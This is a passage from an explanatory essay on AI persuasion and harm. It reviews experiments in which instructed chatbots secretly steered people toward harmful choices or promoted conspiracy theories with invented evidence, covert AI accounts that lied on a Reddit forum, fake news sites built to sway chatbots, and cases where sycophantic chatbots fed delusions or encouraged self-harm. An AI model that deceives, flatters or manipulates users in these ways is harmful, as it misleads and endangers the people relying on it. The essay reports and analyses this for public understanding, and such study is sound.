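A more ordinary danger is an assistant that recommends a bad choice because someone else profits from it. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave 233 people three hypothetical decisions each. Some people chose products, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, and others chose how to deal with an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a cheap tracker with a subscription that would eventually take the buyer over budget.

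Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns and rated them again. All the assistants ran on GPT-4o and had a description of the participant's personality. One tried to help. Another secretly aimed to steer people toward a particular harmful option, and the researchers told it that it would earn points for succeeding. A third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

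| Assistant | Product decisions: moved to a harmful option | Product decisions: moved to the best option | Emotional decisions: moved to a harmful option | Emotional decisions: moved to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Secret aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Secret aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

Giving the assistant a list of tactics as well as a secret aim barely increased the number of harmful choices. A company could therefore make an assistant manipulative by adding a sentence to its instructions, without a psychologist's help. People seldom objected, and more than three quarters of those who had talked to either manipulative assistant called it helpful. In the product decisions, 13% of participants mentioned signs of a hidden motive when the assistant had only a secret aim, and 29% did when it also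 had the tactics. For emotional problems, fewer than 10% did with either assistant.

The experiment probably exaggerates how easily an assistant could lead people to harm themselves. The products did not exist and nobody spent any money. The researchers also decided what counted as harmful, and they included venting about a problem without trying to solve it, which many people would consider normal. Every group had an assistant, so part of the gap in the table comes from the helpful assistant's good advice. The helpful assistant's users also moved to harmful options in more than a quarter of the product decisions according to the paper's results section, or 35.8% according to its summary. But the researchers excluded people with reported physical or mental health conditions, some of whom might have been easier to mislead.

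A second experiment, reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), asked people to choose between two imaginary index funds. One was strictly better than the other, which avoids any argument about which advice was harmful. The share of people who chose the better fund rose by over 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it, and fell by almost 30 points when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people towards the fund they promoted, but less effectively.

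### Telling the model to be accurate

Costello and colleagues' third experiment repeated their second, except that they instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, the share of its checkable claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. GPT-4o remained about as effective at arguing against conspiracy theories.

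The instruction helped in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't try to, and often began arguing against the theory once it started listing facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, it tried but was only 64% as persuasive as the ordinary version.

An AI can still mislead people without saying anything false, which philosophers and psychologists call paltering. It could tell a participant that the US Army secretly sprayed a chemical over St Louis in the 1950s and that aircraft seed clouds to make rain. Both are true, but neither shows that passenger jets spread mind-controlling chemicals. A fact-checker who examined each sentence separately would find little to correct. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the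 second and 5.1 in the third.

The larger weakness is that the instruction works only if someone gives it and the AI follows it. It could stop a company's own chatbot from misleading customers by accident, but not a person who writes the instructions and wants to mislead people, or a superintelligence that had learned to ignore them.

### Models that refuse

The fourth experiment compared four models from different companies, with their normal safeguards and permission to invent evidence.

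| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it tried | Share of claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly did the opposite of what the researchers had asked. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and declined in another 15.6%, so people who talked to it came away believing their theory less. A capable model can therefore be hard to use to mislead people. Companies replace their models within months, so the table is a poor guide to which product is safest now, but it does show that only some developers had chosen to make their models refuse.

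The table also suggests that falsehoods may not be the main reason these models persuade people. Claude made a smaller share of false claims than Grok or Gemini and was at least as persuasive. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the earlier finding that instructing a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

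Refusal protects the public only if every capable model refuses. Someone who wanted to spread a conspiracy theory could have switched to one of the other three models when GPT-5.2 refused to help. They could also remove a model's safeguards, as the researchers did for their first experiment.

### Correcting the damage afterwards

Every participant whom an AI had misled later received a correction. They first read that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. They had held their new belief for only a few minutes and had not become attached to it. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it ended 3.2 points below.

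Correcting a deception is harder in ordinary life than it was in the experiment, because somebody has to discover it, reach the person who was deceived and have that person's trust. In the experiment, the correcting AI had access to everything the first one had said, as well as its secret instructions. An assistant trying to correct a rival's lies would usually not have access to that private conversation. Participants were also corrected immediately, before they could tell a friend, spend money or quarrel with a relative. A person who has believed something for a year, and has lost friends over it, may react differently.

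Researchers also disagree about how well corrections work. Chan and Albarracín reviewed 75 studies on false scientific claims and concluded that attempts to debunk such claims had, on average, failed. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) disputes that conclusion. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) defends the review, partly by distinguishing reducing belief in a false claim from eliminating it. Both sides can be partly right, because a correction can weaken a false belief without eliminating it. The effect of a correction can also fade, so people may need to hear it more than once.

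An imperfect correction, repeated often, could still be very useful against a slow process such as growing political hostility, but it would not help someone who had already taken poison or slaughtered a herd.

### Labels and advance warnings

Telling people that they are talking to an AI does not seem to protect them much. Costello and colleagues told participants in the 2024 experiments that they were talking to an AI, and it still changed their minds. Participants in the later experiments also knew they were talking to an AI when it misled them. Boissin and colleagues found that such dialogues also reduced conspiracy beliefs when people thought the AI was human. These results suggest that the content matters more than the label, though earlier studies typically found people less receptive to advice and corrections labelled as coming from AI.

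A label could instead reveal who benefits from the advice, which seems more relevant to whether it is honest. Greubel and colleagues tested this by presenting the fund chatbot as a bank's and disclosing the bank's interest, but the chatbot influenced people just as much. Participants may have noticed the disclosure and still been unable to tell which of the chatbot's statements to discount. This was one experiment with one kind of choice, and a clearer or more specific disclosure might work better.

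Inoculation means warning people in advance about misleading techniques, usually with examples, so that they recognise them later. None of the experiments above properly tested it. In the closest case, Costello and colleagues stated on their consent form that information in the study might not be accurate, and participants still moved towards false theories. But a sentence on a form doesn't teach anyone how a misleading argument works, so this result is evidence only against vague warnings.

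Researchers have mostly tested inoculation on fixed material such as videos and headlines. A conversation is harder to prepare for, because the AI can respond when someone becomes suspicious. Training people to spot manipulative tactics may also not be enough. In the product decisions that Sabour and colleagues studied, people were more likely to notice a hidden motive when the assistant had a list of such tactics, and training might help them notice the tactics more often. But the assistant without the list did as much harm, and an assistant that misleads people with true statements may use no technique that a trained person would recognise. More hopefully, New Atlas reports that one conversation with the debunking chatbot may have made people less open to conspiracy theories about later events.

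### Company thresholds and the European ban

Google DeepMind keeps a list of dangerous abilities to watch for in its models. King (2026) reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the list now includes an "exploratory" threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company's tests draw on nine studies, some discussed earlier under control groups, with over 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. AI was least effective at manipulating people about health, and success in one area did not predict success in another, so a model that passes a test about investments could still be dangerous on another subject.

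DeepMind has tested Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation. The same model tried to promote a conspiracy theory in 88% of conversations. A threshold for severe harm is not meant to cover every lie, so a model can stay below it and still mislead people whenever someone tells it to.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from the catastrophic risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the document that governs how it tests models for dangerous abilities. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. GPT-5.2, the model that mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, came out after that decision. A company's rules for everyday behaviour can therefore matter more in an ordinary conversation than whether it tracks persuasion as a catastrophic risk. But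 those rules are less reassuring about a future model that is much more persuasive, because the purpose of tracking a risk is to measure that kind of ability.

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way.

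A shopping assistant that secretly steered pensioners into ruinous subscriptions could well fall under these rules. A chatbot that made someone more confident that chemtrails are real probably would not, unless the belief led to a harmful decision. The ban also would not apply if a town council stopped reading the budgets an honest AI drafted for it.

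## Political campaigns and AI persuasion outside experiments

Researchers pay people to listen in experiments, but political campaigns have to persuade voters who would rather be doing something else. Campaigns spend enormous sums on changing minds, and researchers have tested many of them by comparing voters chosen at random to be contacted with voters who were left alone. These tests give a base rate for organised human persuasion. The American midterm elections of November 2026 gave an early look at what happened when campaigns used AI.

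### How little campaigns usually achieve

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero. They found an average effect of zero across 40 earlier field experiments, and again across nine they ran themselves. The new experiments included door-to-door canvassing in Missouri, Florida, North Carolina and Ohio, and gave them ten times as much evidence on personal contact as earlier studies had.

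Party labels are a likely reason. In its account of the research, Mother Jones says party cues are now so strong that nothing works in a general election between the parties. A voter who knows which candidate is the Democrat already knows most of what she needs to choose, so a canvasser can't add much. Mother Jones also describes advertising that seemed to work a few months before an election, but its effect had worn off by Election Day. Changes in people's policy opinions after conversations with AI faded in much the same way.

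Political advertisements are only slightly more persuasive when researchers make sure that people watch them. Alexander Coppock and colleagues (2020) ran 59 randomised experiments on political ads and found small effects, regardless of who made the ads or who saw them.

One exception is Working America, a canvassing organisation that ran small experiments early in a campaign to find which kinds of voter changed their minds, then concentrated on those voters. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition, according to *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017). The gain came from choosing whom to talk to, whereas tailoring the words to each listener added little in the AI experiments. An AI that held thousands of conversations a day could run such tests constantly, so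 it might gain more from finding persuadable people than from arguing better.

Longer conversations are another exception. Broockman and Kalla found in earlier work that canvassers could reduce prejudice against transgender people for months by asking voters about times when others had judged them and listening to the answers. But those voters weren't choosing between two parties, and they had agreed to a fairly personal talk with a stranger, which most people who open the door to a campaigner don't do.

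### Chatbots and candidates

AI has changed people's views of candidates as well as policies. In experiments that Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, people in the United States, Canada and Poland talked to a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates in a national election. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chatbots moved people in all three countries towards the candidate they had liked less. They did so even in the United States before the 2024 presidential election, when most voters had long held firm opinions of Donald Trump.

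David Rand, one of the researchers, told Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that the conversations lasted about six minutes on average and had perhaps three to four times the effect of a standard political advertisement. Such advertisements have little effect, however. If one moved people by one point on a 100-point scale, a chatbot would move them by three or four. As in the policy experiments, the chatbots persuaded people mainly with facts and evidence.

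These results conflict less than they seem to with Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero effect. Everyone in the chatbot experiments had a conversation, whereas many of the people canvassers try to reach are out or unwilling to talk. The field experiments also measured effects at the election, and early effects tended to disappear by then. Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants in the chatbot experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect might not be the same in a real campaign. It could be smaller, because people who dislike being lobbied can ignore a campaign's chatbot, or larger if voters didn't realise that a chatbot was taking sides.

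### The missing swing

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would be superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that this has happened in experiments but argues that there is no sign of it in elections or on social media. Most of his evidence comes from the midterms, which took place two weeks before he wrote.

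Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending and did badly. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, Democrats outperformed the polls by about four points in key races.

This is weak evidence about AI persuasion. Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning* describes one of the advertisements, in which a Democratic candidate for the Senate appears in a dress, singing about transgender children. AI made the pictures, but the television advertisement could not answer a viewer's objections, so there was little reason to expect it to be more persuasive than other advertisements. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements.

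Text messages are a better test, because AI can hold a conversation in them. Campaigns gave chatbots approved material and had them text voters, sometimes to learn what people cared about and sometimes to change their minds. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, paid $170,000 to a company that offers this service. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), 3 million texts from one firm led to a little over 35,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 85 texts. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those, or about two or three of every thousand targeted, stayed in touch with the chatbot for an hour or more.

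Tadepalli and Simon both attribute the gap mainly to attention, which people in experiments have already agreed to give. Tadepalli also thinks their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their views very strongly. Better software may not help campaigns much. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the political texting business say that texts are a limited and annoying tool and that AI won't change that.

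AI makes persuasion cheaper, though perhaps by less than expected. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A campaign with $10 million could then persuade between about 133,000 and 208,000 voters instead of 100,000. AI conversations cost almost nothing to produce, so most of the cost presumably comes from getting people to have them.

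### How reach limits the average

The average effect on a whole population is the share of people reached multiplied by the average effect on each of them. Suppose 10% of voters had one persuasive conversation with an AI and 1.9 pp of the effect lasted for several months, as in the follow-up to the debater experiments. The average shift across all voters would be 0.19 pp. Given the uncertainty about how much lasts, from 0.4 to 3.3 pp, the shift would be between 0.04 and 0.33 pp.

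These points don't translate directly into votes. They come from questions such as the state pension age, and people's views on those are probably easier to change than their choice of party. But a shift of this size could decide a very close election.

The midterms are good evidence that campaign chatbots reached few people, but the same calculation shows why Tadepalli's missing swing is almost no evidence of how the chatbots affected the people they reached. Suppose a campaign texted every voter, 1.7% replied, and the chatbot moved each person who replied by 12.9 pp, the full effect measured just after the conversations in the debater experiments. The average would move by about 0.22 pp, which is too little to detect in an election where the polls were wrong by four points.

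If both campaigns used chatbots, the net shift would shrink further. Chatbots supporting Trump and chatbots supporting Harris both moved the opponent's voters towards their candidate. If one party's chatbot reached 10% of voters and an equally persuasive one from the other party reached 8%, the net shift would be about 0.04 percentage points instead of 0.19. But if both campaigns stirred up anger, those effects would not cancel out.

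### Could it be happening unseen?

Covert persuasion is meant to go unnoticed, so the lack of visible cases could be misleading. Tadepalli's other evidence is OpenAI's reports on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread, and many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These operations clearly failed, but OpenAI can only report the ones it catches. An operation that posted less and blended in better would be more effective and less likely to appear in a report.

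AI did much better in one test, in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Linch (2026) reports in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98% of human users. The accounts also lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Linch finds the test more realistic than most experiments because anyone using AI to seize power would lie too.

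The dishonesty in the test was realistic, but the AI didn't have to win people's attention, because people on that forum have asked strangers to argue with them. The test therefore fits Simon's view that the hard part is getting someone to listen. Linch still rates current AI between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in the broad sense, mainly because its effects in the world look so small. That rating combines skill with access to an audience. If access is what AI lacks, its influence could grow quickly once it has an audience, even if it gets no better at arguing.

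### When the voter starts the conversation

About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). That is roughly a fifth of all adults. The Hindustan Times article cites a trade survey in which at least 38% of voters had received election information from an AI search summary.

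NPR describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours one evening going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He started the conversation, told the chatbot what he believed and asked it about each race. Voters almost never give a campaign's chatbot that kind of attention. Tadepalli's argument applies to AI that has to find an audience, so it gives little reassurance about an assistant that people choose to consult.

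ChatGPT told Johnson that it shouldn't try to manipulate his political views or tell him how to vote. If popular assistants don't campaign for anyone, mass persuasion may be absent partly because of their makers' choices, which a different owner could reverse. The makers' restraint is also uneven. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that some chatbots gave users lists of candidates to vote for.

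An assistant may also persuade people when nobody has told it to. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 conversations that began with everyday questions from Reddit. They told the models to be persuasive in some conversations and gave only minimal instructions in others. When not told to persuade, the models used at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of popular human replies to the same questions. The models relied mostly on logic and framing, while people more often appealed to negative emotions or personal experience.

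The study counted persuasion techniques but did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Giving a reason counts as a technique, so "book early, because prices rise in summer" would qualify. Longer replies also have room for more techniques. The result therefore shows that chatbots constantly give people reasons to believe or do things, which is much of what makes them useful, but it is not evidence that they control what people think.

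People may resist those reasons less when they come from a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw no point in arguing. Labelling a chatbot as AI could therefore weaken people's defences, at least on a subject as harmless as exercise. People asked to abandon their party might argue back whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a person.

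Some of this influence would not show up in an average. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select information that supports a voter's existing leaning, making the voter more confident without teaching them much. If that happened to equal numbers of voters on both sides, average opinion would not move, but both groups would be harder to persuade of anything else.

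Chatbots can also affect elections without persuading anyone, by giving voters wrong information about how to vote. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy, tested seven AI services in October 2026 and found that 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Errors in 5.9% could cause a voter to miss a deadline, come on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about a third of the time. Its maker, Anthropic, said the testing method may have bypassed some of its safeguards, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results through Claude's ordinary website.

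### Writing for the chatbot

Campaigns have got around the attention problem by influencing the sources that chatbots use. Some of this is harmless. A candidate for a transit board in the Denver area found that chatbots didn't recognise the election he was running in, so he had profiles of himself and his opponents put on Ballotpedia, an election reference site. Marketplace reports that candidates now ask consultants how to improve what AI says about them. But a cybersecurity firm also found dozens of apparently AI-generated websites posing as local newspapers, which seemed designed to trick chatbots into describing certain candidates for Congress favourably.

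A voter who would ignore a campaign text might believe the same claim from an assistant he has consulted all year about recipes and job applications. He would think he had looked it up himself. The influence is probably greatest in minor races. Several voters told NPR that they used chatbots for contests with little news coverage, where voters know less and may have no party label or second newspaper to check a misleading answer against.

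### Repeated contact and a single assistant

The 0.19 pp figure assumes that a tenth of the electorate each have one conversation, months before the vote. The next table changes those assumptions. The effects per person come from the debater experiments. The shares of people reached are invented, except for the 1.7% reply rate and the half of adults who use chatbots.

| Situation | Share of voters reached | Effect on each (pp) | Average shift (pp) |
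|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation, months before the vote | 10% | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| One conversation just before the vote | 10% | 12.9 | 1.29 |
| A texting campaign just before the vote | 1.7% | 12.9 | 0.22 |
| One assistant that half of adults use, one conversation months before | 50% | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| The same assistant, returning to the subject often enough to prevent fading | 50% | 12.9 | 6.45 |

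The last row would be a very large effect, about thirty times the first. It assumes that the AI reaches more people and keeps returning to the subject, but not that it becomes more persuasive. It also assumes that effects don't add up, because each conversation only restores what the listener has lost since the last one. The real effect could be smaller if people got bored or noticed that an assistant they use for recipes kept mentioning the same candidate, or larger if they came to trust it. Jones and Bergen suggested in 2024 that frequent users might start to defer to AI, or that its additional influence might be negligible, and no experiment has settled the question since.

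The scenario in the last row also requires a single owner who wants one result. If voters divided their time between several assistants with different leanings, much of the effect would cancel out, as it does between rival campaigns. A dominant assistant would have no rival to offset it, much like German radio after the Nazis took it over. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that refusing to use the assistant might not help, because it could still reach a person through their allies and social media.

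Political bias in a dominant assistant would be easier to detect than a thousand fake accounts, at least if the assistant treated everyone alike. Anyone could ask it about both candidates and publish the answers, as the nonprofit did with questions about voting. An assistant that favoured a candidate only in long private conversations, with users who already partly agreed, could pass that test. To detect this, researchers would need to see real conversations or recruit ordinary users and track their views over months. They would have to compare those recruits with similar people who used a different assistant or none.

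## Chatbots, delusions and self-harm

Some people have developed delusions or died by suicide after weeks or months of private conversation with a chatbot. Many of them had far more contact with an AI than participants in the persuasion experiments did, and researchers could not ethically try to cause such harm. Much of what the public knows about these cases comes from lawsuits, in which families present one side, and from chat logs that users or relatives chose to share.

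### Three cases in court

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters. She said he had spent months in a romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot (CBS News, *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide linked to Character.AI*). *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that she also claimed he withdrew from his family and that the platform did not respond adequately when he mentioned self-harm.

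Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents about them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful.

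In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes separate lawsuits on behalf of the two estates. Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that his mother was spying on him and convinced him that she was trying to kill him.

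The companies have admitted much less than the families allege. OpenAI denies blame for Adam's death and attributes it at least partly to his misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. On the day the Raines sued, though, the company published *Helping people when they need it most*, which made no admission about Adam's case but acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, and that its safeguards needed to become more reliable in long conversations. Character.AI announced in late 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

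No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot caused any of these deaths. In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others. The Florida filing called the agreement a "mediated settlement in principle" (Gulf News, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*). The parties did not disclose the terms, and a settlement does not establish who was at fault. Dupré (2026) reported in October that Character.AI was bankrupt (*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

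In a procedural ruling in April 2026, a federal judge let the Soelberg estate's case continue alongside his mother's, because whether ChatGPT contributed to her murder is partly a different question from whether it contributed to his suicide.

The Raine case is still pending. The Superior Court of California's order (2026) on coordinating the ChatGPT cases lists it, and MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that a judge has appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side. Swift (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years, and that in July the lawyers expected about two dozen lawsuits to become 50 or more.

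State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more states in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). In November Oregon asked for at least $2 billion, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). The main charge in the October lawsuits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. A state might win on that charge without the court deciding whether ChatGPT caused any particular death.

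### How agreement can feed a delusion

A delusion is a fixed belief that someone keeps despite evidence against it. The usual explanation for how chatbots strengthen delusions begins with sycophancy, their tendency to agree with users and flatter them even when this makes their answers less accurate. Companies train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and people often rate answers they agree with more highly.

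In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had focused too much on users' short-term feedback. Researchers have since found sycophancy in other versions of ChatGPT.

Suppose a man who has lost his job and is sleeping badly tells a chatbot that he may have found a flaw in modern physics. The chatbot calls the idea promising, so he explains it at greater length. The chatbot's praise becomes part of the text it responds to, and a sceptical reply would contradict what it has already told him. If the chatbot has a memory, it can carry the theory into the next conversation as an established fact. His wife doubts the theory, so he stops discussing it with her and talks to the chatbot instead. Each time he returns, he is more confident and makes a stronger claim, and the chatbot agrees with it.

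This man gradually isolates himself because the chatbot is more agreeable company, whereas Jim Jones deliberately cut his followers off from outsiders. Memory could also help protect users, since a chatbot that remembered a user's earlier despair could respond more carefully to a question that looked harmless on its own. OpenAI has tested "safety summaries" as part of its work on recognising risks that become clear only over time.

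Psychiatrists have not established that such delusions develop this way, and *Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 review, concludes that little is known about the exact mechanisms. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that the delusions arise from a person's vulnerabilities combined with the chatbot's sycophancy and tendency to invent facts. If so, a chatbot that is harmless to one person could be dangerous to another.

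### Can the loop mislead a careful person?

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated the loop with a user who reasons perfectly. She must choose between a true claim and a false one, which she at first thinks equally likely. In each round she states an opinion, and the more confident she is in a claim, the more often she states it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of supporting the true claim, and reports one of them.

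An impartial chatbot chooses what to report at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever supports the opinion she has just stated, inventing evidence if necessary. She believes the chatbot is impartial, so each report in favour of the false claim multiplies her odds on that claim by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. One report raises her confidence from 50% to 60%. If she hears twelve more reports for the false claim than against it, her odds reach 1.5^12, about 130 to 1, and she is more than 99% sure. As her confidence grows, she states the false claim more often, so the chatbot supports it more often.

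The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. The user almost never became 99% sure of the false claim with an impartial chatbot, but did so in half the conversations with one that was always sycophantic. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in a tenth of its replies misled her more often than an impartial one. A chatbot that made things up at random also misled her, but less often, because its inventions did not follow her opinions.

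Forcing the chatbot to report only true evidence only partly solved the problem. At least one of the two pieces of evidence supports the false claim 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), so a chatbot that picks which piece to report can support the claim that often, compared with 40% if it picked at random. Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped only partly.

The simulation shows that someone doesn't have to be foolish to fall into the loop, but it can't be used to estimate how often real people do. The simulated user has no friends or newspapers to consult, and it starts with no opinion. It was misled less often when the researchers gave it a stronger initial belief in the truth.

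Two real cases suggest that being suspicious of a chatbot may not be enough to protect users from delusions. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and he cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. Allan Brooks came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chandra and colleagues report that both men eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling.

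### What 19 users' conversations looked like

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had caused psychological harm, according to the users or their relatives. (This Moore is not the scholar of Jonestown.) All the logs contained signs of delusional thinking, and one user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The researchers used an AI to label the messages and checked a sample themselves.

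The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages according to the paper's results, or more than 80% according to its introduction. In 37.5% of messages they told users that the users or their ideas had grand significance, and in about a fifth the chatbots claimed or implied that they were conscious. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within the next three messages.

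Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, but devoted users might have talked longer anyway.

The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in danger. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, but encouraged or enabled it in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 17% and 33%.

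These rates describe only conversations that went badly, because the researchers looked for people who had suffered harm. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot rule out that chatbots flatter unharmed users just as often. If they do, sycophancy could still have contributed to the delusions, but it would not explain why these 19 people became delusional when many other users did not.

### How many users show signs of a crisis

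OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress in a given week. The last column shows how many people its percentages would be out of 100 million users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 70,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 150,000 |
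| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 150,000 |

Some people belong in more than one row. The figures also cover only one week, so the share over a year could be much higher if different people have a crisis each week.

OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to count because they are rare. Suppose one user in 10,000 has a condition and a program classifies 99% of people correctly. Among a million users, it would find 99 of the 100 who have the condition, but it would also flag about 10,000 who don't. The program could also miss people, for example if they describe their plans indirectly. Moore and colleagues also found false positives when they reread the messages their AI had flagged. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal, but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent.

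Psychiatrists have so far mostly collected individual cases. A Danish team that searched psychiatric case notes found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed their mental health. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) reviewed 35 reports of psychotic symptoms that began or worsened around the time of chatbot use. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, a support group, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling, and they cite links between serious cases and at least 14 deaths. A rate can't be calculated from these counts because nobody knows how many cases went unreported, and the same case may appear in more than one count.

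### Why the figures do not show causation

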